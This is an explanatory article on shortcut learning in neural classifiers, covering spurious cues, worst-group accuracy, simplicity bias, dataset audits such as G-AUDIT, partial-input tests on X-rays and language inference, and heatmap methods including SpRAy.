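# Detecting shortcut learning in neural classifiers and showing that a model uses many genuine features

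## What a shortcut is and why test accuracy hides it

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images or passages of text, into categories. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers give the program a training set of inputs, each with the right answer (the label) attached, and an optimisation algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce a penalty for wrong answers, called the loss. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set of inputs not used in training. Usually both sets come from one collection, split at random. A high test score is good evidence that the classifier has learned more than the individual training examples, but much weaker evidence about what it has learned, because any regularity in the collection, even an accidental one, appears in both sets.

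### Cues, genuine features and shortcuts

A cue is any property of an input that could help predict its label. A genuine feature is a cue that is tied to the label's meaning, according to domain knowledge, and should still predict the label in new settings. For example, clouding in the lung is a genuine feature for a pneumonia classifier. A spurious cue predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the label's meaning. A shortcut is a spurious cue that a trained model uses to make predictions.

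The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The paper also gives a toy example in which the training images always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images of the same kind, but did no better than chance once the stars and moons could appear anywhere. At least three rules solve the original task, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work on a test set drawn from the same source, so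 telling them apart requires images that differ systematically from the training data.

Psychologists met this problem in the early 1900s, when a German horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic questions. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Machine-learning researchers borrowed his name for this kind of shortcut, and one of their best-known examples is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag.

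*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's terms, distinguishes two origins of spurious cues. Some correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear on water more often than landbirds do. Others arise from the way people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. More careful sampling would remove the signature, but most waterbirds would still appear on water. The survey also points out that the task determines which cues are spurious. Someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would want the model to use the background, and experts disagree about harder cases. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that no single formal definition is generally accepted.

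### Correlated, encoded, used

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims: that a cue correlates with the label in the data, that the model encodes the cue, and that the model uses it. Each needs its own evidence. Counting labels with and without the cue establishes a correlation and doesn't require a model. A model encodes a cue if someone can recover the cue from its internal activations, typically by training a small classifier called a probe. A model uses a cue to the extent that its output changes when only the cue changes.

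Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed that a network can leave a perfectly predictive feature largely unencoded and still encode features irrelevant to its task. They generated images in which they controlled shape, colour and texture separately. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, a trained network encoded colour almost perfectly and shape considerably less well, in some layers less well than before training. Networks trained to classify by one property still encoded the other two above chance, although neither was related to the label. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a feature. Even in an untrained network, which has no task, a probe recovered the shape or texture of letter images more than 60% of the time, where guessing would succeed 4.3% of the time.

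### Two models with the same accuracy

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from sick patients and 500 from healthy ones. A tag appears on 475 of the sick patients' images and 25 of the healthy patients' images. One model uses only the tag and predicts "sick" whenever it is present. Another uses signs of the disease itself and is correct 95% of the time in every group.

| Group | Images | Accuracy, tag only | Accuracy, disease |
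|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tag | 475 | 100% | 95% |
| Sick, no tag | 25 | 0% | 95% |
| Healthy, tag | 25 | 0% | 95% |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | 100% | 95% |
| All images | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

Both models make 50 mistakes, so their overall scores are identical, but the mistakes fall in different groups. The disease reader gets 5% of the images wrong in each of the four groups. The tag reader is right on all 950 images where the tag points to the correct label, and wrong on all 50 images in the counterexample groups, where the tag points to the wrong label. At a hospital that puts tags on sick and healthy patients equally often, the tag reader's accuracy would drop to 50%.

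Worst-group accuracy makes the difference visible. Divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected cue, compute the accuracy within each, and report the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups *g* of (correct predictions in *g* ÷ images in *g*)

Here it is 0% for the tag reader and 95% for the disease reader.

Trained networks show the same kind of gap, though a less complete one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds that usually matched the bird's habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network's test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour was the label and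 gender the spurious cue, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. For a language model judging whether one sentence follows from another, with negation words such as "never" as the spurious cue, they were 82.5% and 65.7%. Training accuracy did not reveal these gaps, because it was at least 99.9% even in the worst groups. The networks had fitted the rare exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The size of the gap varies with the training set-up. Also on Waterbirds, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, report 81.08% on average and 34.41% in one group.

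Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if someone already suspects the cue and has recorded it for every test image. Counterexample groups also tend to be small. In the X-ray example each holds 25 images, so a single image changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points. A low score can also have other causes, such as harder images in that group, so it is a reason to test directly whether the model relies on the cue.

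### Why training favours shortcuts

Training supplies inputs and labels but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. Steinmann and colleagues give this as the first reason shortcuts arise, since a rule based on the background can lower the loss just as a rule based on the bird can. This explains why a shortcut is possible, but not why networks so often learn one when the data also contain a genuine feature that predicts the label at least as well.

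Simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple functions, partly explains why networks rely on shortcuts. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that this bias, which researchers had mostly valued for helping large networks generalise, can also make them ignore other predictive cues. The paper defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to achieve the best accuracy possible from that cue alone. A linear cue needs one, and a "slab" cue, along which the two classes alternate in *k* bands, needs *k* − 1. The researchers trained networks on data in which one linear cue and many slab cues each predicted the label perfectly, then shuffled cues between inputs to see which ones the networks used. Shuffling the linear cue reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab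 cues, as many as 249, left it unchanged.

The same thing happened with images. Each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to learn from the vehicles alone.

In one experiment, the simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex cues could give 100%. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% on the test set, but those trained with it scored about 95% and ignored all the other cues. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. The datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to natural data.

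Counting the pieces of a boundary is one way to measure how easy a cue is, but a broader approach separates how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy cue, which a single linear layer can read, and the other half carried a hard cue, which requires a parity computation. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, yet the networks relied more on the easy cue even when it matched only 80% of the time. In their image experiments, the networks generally came to rely on the cue that a probe could best recover before any training. This suggests that probing an untrained network is a way to guess, with little compute, which cues a model will pick up.

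Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave the two properties names and varied them independently. Predictivity is the probability that the cue alone gives the right label. Availability covers whatever makes the cue easier to extract, such as a larger scale in the input or a larger area of an image. Since the two cues in their data were correlated, even a statistically ideal classifier would give the weaker one some weight, so they measured the excess:

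shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Networks over-relied on a shortcut that was 85% predictive but scaled up 64 times, even though the core cue was 90% predictive. Deeper networks did so more, while purely linear models showed comparatively little bias.

Their mathematical analysis uses several approximations to derive a simple rule for very wide two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when *a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂. Here *a* is the scale of the cue, and *μ* is a number that rises with predictivity. It is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this rule, a modest advantage in availability is enough to make the network more sensitive to the less predictive cue, whose scale needs to be only about 1.24 times that of the other.

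Image backgrounds have that advantage because they cover more pixels than the object does. Hermann and colleagues found that shrinking the background of Waterbirds images, or removing its colour, raised accuracy on the counterexamples. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) similarly reports that in tasks that depend on texture, networks learned from a few low-frequency components of the image (its broad, gradual variations), although the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

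More data helps only if the genuine rule predicts the labels better than the shortcut does. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a rule that reads the tag is right 95% of the time and a longer rule that reads the disease is right 99% of the time. Correcting the labels takes about 0.29 bits per image under the tag rule and 0.08 under the disease rule. The disease rule therefore saves about 206 bits over 1,000 images, which may not offset its extra length, and about 206,000 bits over a million images, which probably does. If the disease rule were also right only 95% of the time, it would save nothing over the tag rule at any dataset size. This fits the observation by Geirhos and colleagues that shortcut opportunities persist in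 very large datasets. Marty and colleagues also warn that extra data can make it worthwhile to learn complex cues that are themselves unreliable.

### Architecture, learning rate and early exposure

Whether some networks or training settings are safer than others is less clear, and the recent results conflict.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a small white patch to images, with its position giving away the class, then tested the networks with and without it. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, lost the least accuracy without the patch. Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and weigh them against one another, lost the most. A follow-up by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, found transformers without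 positional encodings especially prone to ignoring the rest of the image. But Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, found the opposite order. They trained networks on digits whose texture always matched the label. On images where the texture and digit conflicted, a small convolutional network got 3.2% right, compared with 48.0% for a small attention-based one. The ranking seems to depend on the kind of shortcut, so choosing a particular architecture does not guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts.

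Studies also disagree about the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that larger rates consistently reduced reliance on spurious cues across several datasets and architectures. Suhail and Sethi found that larger rates increased it.

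The results most likely differ because only Barsbey and colleagues' training data contained counterexamples. Their spurious cue pointed to the wrong label in a small share of training images, 2.5% or 10% in most of the datasets they built. They propose that a network first learns the spurious cue, and that a large learning rate then makes its outputs more extreme. The loss shrinks towards zero on images where the cue works but keeps growing on the counterexamples, until they dominate the updates and the network stops relying on the cue. Suhail and Sethi's patch always matched the label, so there were no counterexamples to start this correction.

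The optimisation algorithm may matter as well. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam, the usual default, resists simplicity bias better than plain gradient descent. Shah and colleagues had found the bias on their own data with every optimiser they tried.

Park and colleagues overlaid textures on ordinary photographs and varied how often the texture matched the object. In one experiment, they left pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a final classifier on top. When the texture matched the object in 10% of training images, which is chance level, the classifier correctly classified 56.9% of images whose texture conflicted with the object. When the texture always matched in training, accuracy on those conflicting images fell to 11.4%, while accuracy on matching images was 100%. A network can therefore learn the shortcut in its last layer alone, even if its other layers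 were not trained on these images.

They also trained whole networks from scratch. Networks first trained on unreliable textures classified 30.5% of conflicting images correctly, against 8.8% for those first trained on textures that matched the class 75% of the time. One more pass through data with reliable textures cut the 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. An audit done before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the fine-tuned model.

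## Auditing the dataset for cues that predict the label

A classifier can learn a shortcut only if the data contains a spurious cue, so auditors can do much of their work before training. They identify which properties of the inputs predict the label, and which of those a network could learn. These findings describe the dataset, so they still hold when developers change the architecture or retrain.

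### An inventory of how the data were collected

The auditor starts by listing everything that varied while people gathered, processed and labelled the data. For medical images this usually includes the clinic, the device, the year, the original image size, the person who assigned the label and any treatment the patient had already received. Each can correlate with the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the disease.

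ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a set of skin-cancer photographs from two clinics, one that mainly treated high-risk patients and one that was a general dermatology practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs to track the growth of lesions. A model could therefore learn to treat a ruler or a certain image quality as a sign of cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a similar problem in a model that produced 40% more false positives when an image showed clinicians' pen marks on the skin.

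A dataset's documentation is a starting point, but it can leave things out. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), an audit of machine-written training problems for language models, reports an irregularity in the coding problems. The dataset's description did not reveal it, and the auditors found it by reading individual items after an odd classifier result.

### Utility and detectability

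A thorough inventory contains too many candidate cues to test one by one, so G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks them. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to text and tables. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work, according to a July 2026 report in ICT&health, but the G-AUDIT figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

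The method gives each attribute, meaning each recorded property of the inputs, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute tells about the label. For an attribute *A* and a label *Y*, it is their mutual information:

utility = MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

Here H(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the attribute. In the hypothetical X-ray dataset, half the patients are sick, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing whether the tag is present reduces it to 0.29 bits, so the tag's utility is 0.71. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the score so that an attribute identical to the label gets 1, and they correct for chance agreement, which depends on the number of categories.

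A useful attribute is dangerous only if the classifier can perceive it. The classifier receives the image without the table of attributes, so the second score, detectability, measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input alone. If *Â* is the network's prediction of the attribute, the basic version is:

detectability = MI(*A*; *Â*)

The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Assemble the label and the attributes for every input, and sort continuous attributes such as age into bins.
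2. Compute the utility of each attribute. This requires no model.
3. Divide the dataset into several equal parts. Train a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the input, then record its predictions on the part left out.
4. Repeat until every input has a prediction from a network that did not train on it, and compute detectability from all the predictions.
5. Rank the attributes, and ask domain experts about those that score high on both measures.

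The basic formula has a flaw when an attribute correlates with the label. A network can recognise the disease and guess the attribute from it, even if the attribute leaves no trace in the image. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact". They left a set of skin images unchanged and invented an attribute whose values merely correlated with the diagnosis. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted this non-existent attribute well above chance. The remedy is to measure what the prediction reveals about the attribute among inputs with the same label:

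detectability given the label = CMI(*Â*; *A* | *Y*) = H(*Â* | *Y*) − H(*Â* | *A*, *Y*)

On this measure, the invisible attribute's score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while visible attributes kept their scores. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, too faint for people to see, scored 0.997. The score fell to 0.05 at a standard deviation of 0.01 and to about zero at 0.001.

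G-AUDIT does something similar by training a separate network for each label. An auditor who does this should still calculate the score within each label, because pooling the predictions reintroduces the original flaw if each network simply predicts the most common attribute value for its label.

The correction suits tasks in which the label affects the input, as when a disease changes an X-ray. It gives misleading results when the input affects the label, as when a patient's condition on admission affects whether the patient dies. Drenkow and colleagues give an example in which, even if trauma wounds and disease are unrelated among patients in general, a patient who died without wounds is more likely to have had a disease, so looking only at deaths creates a link between the two. G-AUDIT therefore uses the basic formula for tasks in which the input affects the label.

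### Results for skin lesions

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions. They grouped the diagnoses as malignant or benign and excluded images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
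| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, image height and image width rank highest on both scores. Each can serve as a proxy for the camera or the clinic, although none describes the skin. The networks recovered the original height and width even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so standardising the format does not remove this cue.

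Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility, meaning a model could not improve its predictions by using skin colour alone. The model may still be less accurate for some skin colours, for example because they have few training images. The scores are also calculated for each attribute separately, so two attributes that predict the label only in combination would each have a utility of zero.

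A genuine feature can also score high on both measures, so the ranking cannot replace expert judgement. In their earlier audit of HAM10000, another skin-lesion collection, Pavlak and colleagues set aside age, sex and location on the body because these are clinically relevant. Among the remaining attributes, they ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings. However, skin colour had no utility in ISIC 2019, so an audit of one collection is a poor guide to another, even for the same task.

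The audits of other kinds of data also found traces of the collection process. In 5,201 excerpts from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. Specialty was correlated with both, because the obstetrics patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In a table of 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A missing value can reflect what the staff chose to measure, which may differ between hospitals.

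### Turning a utility score into a possible loss

If the label and the attribute each had two equally common values, a utility of 0.05 would mean that they matched about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Drenkow and colleagues added a calibration step with a synthetic attribute to find out how much damage such a weak cue could do.

The auditor inserts an artificial mark that any network can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. The mark initially matches the label perfectly. The auditor then flips it on a random selection of inputs to lower its utility (how well it predicts the label), and trains a classifier at each level of utility. The auditor tests each classifier on data where the mark relates to the label as it did in training, and again on data where the mark always indicates the wrong label. The difference in AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive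 case above a random negative one) is the estimated worst-case loss at that utility. For a real attribute, the auditor reads off the estimated loss at that attribute's utility.

The estimated loss for year, height and width in ISIC 2019 was about 0.2, a large drop for such a weak cue. This fits the finding of Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues that networks rely too heavily on cues that are easy to extract.

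The estimate assumes that the real attribute is as easy to detect as the watermark, and that its relation to the label reverses completely. In a new clinic, the relation would more often weaken or disappear, so the loss would be smaller. The estimate could also be too low, because it covers one attribute at a time and a model might combine several. It is most useful for deciding which attributes to test first.

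Pavlak and colleagues found some evidence that the two scores predict harm. They tested 36 combinations of artificial marks and levels of bias. Among marks with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in AUC. The screening missed four of the 36 combinations, all involving very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers.

### Hiding the part that matters

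G-AUDIT can score only the attributes in the table. A partial-input test doesn't require a list of candidate cues. The auditor hides the part of the input that should determine the label and checks whether a model can still predict it. Training a new model on the incomplete inputs shows what information the rest of the data contains. Testing an existing model on them gives evidence about that model, but the result is harder to interpret because a large blacked-out area is unlike anything in its training data.

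In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. They trained networks to recognise five conditions from full images, from images without the lungs and from images of the lungs alone. For each kind of masking, they made one version that followed the outline of the lungs and another that used a rectangle, which hides the lungs' shape and usually covers more.

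Networks trained and tested with the whole lung rectangle blacked out still did well. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. Networks trained on full images did better when tested with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the outlined lungs visible, their AUC for some conditions was close to or below 0.5, the level of guessing.

An AUC above 0.5 is easy to reach, however, because ordinary facts about a patient also predict disease. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on birth year, sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, without any images. It reached an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks scored higher than this baseline on images without the lungs, so they used other cues, either alone or together with these three facts.

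Masking may also leave genuine features in view. The heart remains partly visible when a mask follows the outline of the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the mask's edge. To check, Sourget and colleagues showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The resident found two of the 35 cases in images without the lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. This makes it unlikely that the networks relied only on signs that clinicians know, though one resident and a few dozen cases are too few to be sure.

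A test on images from another hospital was less informative than the researchers had hoped. On full images from the American ChestX-ray14 collection, networks trained without the lung rectangle scored 0.52 to 0.58, as expected if they had learned cues peculiar to PadChest. But networks trained only on the outlined lungs scored little better, at 0.53 to 0.60.

Sourget and colleagues also examined 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, labelled for glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma largely from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested with the disc hidden reached an AUC of 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a rectangle, while those that saw only the outlined disc reached 0.78. By this test, the data appeared free of spurious cues. The researchers then enlarged the visible region around the disc in only one class of images,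 and the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The network was sensitive to the size of the region, although disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. Hiding the disc cannot reveal a spurious cue of this kind, because the cue is hidden along with it.

Sourget and colleagues describe similar earlier tests. Bissoto and colleagues removed the lesion from skin images. Haynes and colleagues found that networks could still separate healthy from unhealthy patients in COVID-19 X-rays with the lungs removed. Hemelings and colleagues obtained good results on glaucoma without the optic disc, but this plausibly doesn't indicate a shortcut, since glaucoma also damages nerve fibres elsewhere in the retina.

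### Language inference with half the question missing

Partial-input tests are especially easy to interpret in natural language inference because the task requires two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences. A model that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

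*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that in Poliak's experiments, a model that saw only the hypothesis beat the majority-class baseline on six of ten datasets. The hypotheses help predict the label because of how people wrote them. For widely used datasets such as SNLI, paid workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many fell into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) gives an example in which the premise says that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The implied hypothesis drops the details and mentions "at least three people", the open one adds a purpose, providing for her family, and the contradiction inserts "not". A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs can exploit such patterns, which the paper calls annotation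 artifacts.

Recent studies still find these artefacts, including in newer datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that a hypothesis-only model most associates with contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that artefacts remain when language models write the hypotheses instead of paid workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share patterns that differ from those of human writers.

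A hypothesis-only score well above the baseline shows that part of the dataset can be solved without doing the task, but not that a model given both sentences solves it that way. Even when the score is at the baseline, there may be cues in the relation between the sentences, such as the number of words they share.

### Chest drains, a cue that needed new labels

Some cues are visible in the images but absent from the records. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax (a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall) by inserting a tube to drain the air, and X-rays taken afterwards show the tube. A classifier that learns to detect these tubes will find patients who have already been diagnosed, and may miss the untreated patients who most need detection.

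Chest tubes can correlate strongly with the pneumothorax label. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites work by Majkowska and colleagues in which more than 70% of pneumothorax cases had chest tubes. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects, dropped by 13.2% on images without tubes. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports that about half the pneumothorax images in a dataset used by Niehues and colleagues showed drains, and it excluded such images from its own data. The lower sensitivity may not come entirely from a shortcut, since doctors often leave small collapses undrained and these are harder to see.

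Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would have found the drain problem automatically. It could have done so only if someone had recorded the drains, and two of the standard collections, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, came without drain labels. Nor is masking the lungs a reliable substitute, because the mask can hide the drain too. Researchers have had to create the labels, in several ways:

- **Labelling by hand.** For Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data-science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled CheXpert images independently and discussed their disagreements. They continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.
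- **Combining experts and non-experts.** *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023) began with 5,302 pneumothorax images from NIH-CXR14. A radiologist had already labelled drains in 1,592 images, which the researchers kept for checking the quality of the new labels. After they also removed other images of the same patients, 3,709 remained for the non-experts.
- **Mining reports.** *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) searched the written reports of another collection, MIMIC-CXR, for terms such as "pigtail catheter", trained a drain detector on the matching images and ran it on the NIH images.
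- **Extending a small set of labels.** *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a detector on existing drain labels for part of CheXpert, applied it to all the frontal images and kept only its most confident predictions.

Automatic labels save work but introduce errors. The detector in the last example had an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, half with drains. Because the test set is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 0.74 to 0.94 by a standard approximation. Keeping only the detector's confident predictions reduces the errors, but it probably also favours images with conspicuous drains, which would make the cue look easier to detect than it is.

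The choice of images to label also limits what an auditor can measure. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) notes that all 3,709 non-expert labels belong to pneumothorax cases. An auditor can use these labels to compare a model's sensitivity with and without drains, but not to measure how well drains predict pneumothorax, which also depends on how often drains appear in patients without it.

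### A risky attribute may go unused

Even a complete set of labels shows only which shortcuts are available to a model. As *UNMASK* (2026) points out, a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with the label. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* describes an audit in which a classifier first detected a statistically real signal in the training problems. The auditors then tested whether the signal changed how much language models relied on a shortcut, and found no measurable difference. They recommend running such a test, where computing resources allow, before redesigning a dataset to remove a cue.

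## Finding suspicious cues by summarising explanations over many inputs

Auditors often start looking for cues in a trained model with heatmaps, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Heatmaps can therefore draw attention to a cue that nobody thought to record. But each heatmap explains only one prediction, so researchers compute them for hundreds or thousands of inputs and look for recurring patterns to learn about the model as a whole.

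### Three ways to compute a heatmap

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which is how fast the model's score for a class changes when one pixel changes slightly. The gradient can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose a model's score for "sick" rises from 0 to 1 as a hospital tag goes from black to half brightness, and then stays at 1. At full brightness, a slight change to the tag doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the tag would bring the score down to 0.

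Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, solves this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The score for pixel *i* is:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

Here *f* is the model's score for the class, *x* is the input, *x*′ is the baseline, and *α* is the position along the path. In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1 and the tag gets full credit. The pixel scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). A pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline, a black mark gets no credit even if the model relies on it.

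Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ ÷ *Z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

In this formula, *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and *Z*ⱼ is the sum of all contributions to *j*. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

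Grad-CAM uses the small activation maps in a late layer of a convolutional network, each of which shows where in the image the network detected a certain pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap is smooth but coarse, and can blur a small tag into its surroundings.

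Explanation methods can disagree about the same network. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues trained networks to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). As the networks learned to dig tunnels at the sides of the wall, the tunnels' layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores rose, while a plain gradient heatmap gave the tunnels no weight.

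### Why a few heatmaps are weak evidence

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that a model can rely on a shortcut and still produce many reasonable heatmaps, because not every input contains the cue. If a fifth of the images in a class carry a tag, an auditor who looks at five random ones has a 33% chance of seeing no tag. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs 14 images, or 299 if only 1% of the images carry the tag. These figures assume random selection, but an author who picks heatmaps to illustrate a paper is more likely to choose clear and convincing ones.

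A heatmap also shows only where a cue is, not what it is. A bright patch over a patient's lung could reflect the disease, the texture of the image or a colour cast. When two cues occupy the same pixels, the heatmap can't separate them. Heatmaps can misrepresent what a model uses, and researchers check for this by planting known shortcuts.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort a large collection of heatmaps into groups, so that a person needs to inspect only a few examples from each. It works on one class at a time:

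1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. The researchers used 20 × 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Build a similarity graph. Each heatmap is a point, and a link joins two points if either is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours. The researchers set *k* to the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix and look for a gap between the smallest eigenvalues and the rest. The number of eigenvalues before the gap suggests the number of clusters.
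5. Assign the heatmaps to clusters, then inspect the images and heatmaps in each one.

The Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* records which heatmaps are linked and *D* records how many links each has. If we give every heatmap a number *v*, multiplying by *L* gives, for heatmap *i*, the sum of *v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ over all its neighbours *j*. Suppose one cluster has no links to the rest. If we give its members the number 1 and all other heatmaps 0, neighbours always have equal numbers, so every sum is zero. Each isolated cluster therefore produces one eigenvalue of exactly zero. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, which raises these eigenvalues slightly above zero. Three eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump therefore suggest three clusters.

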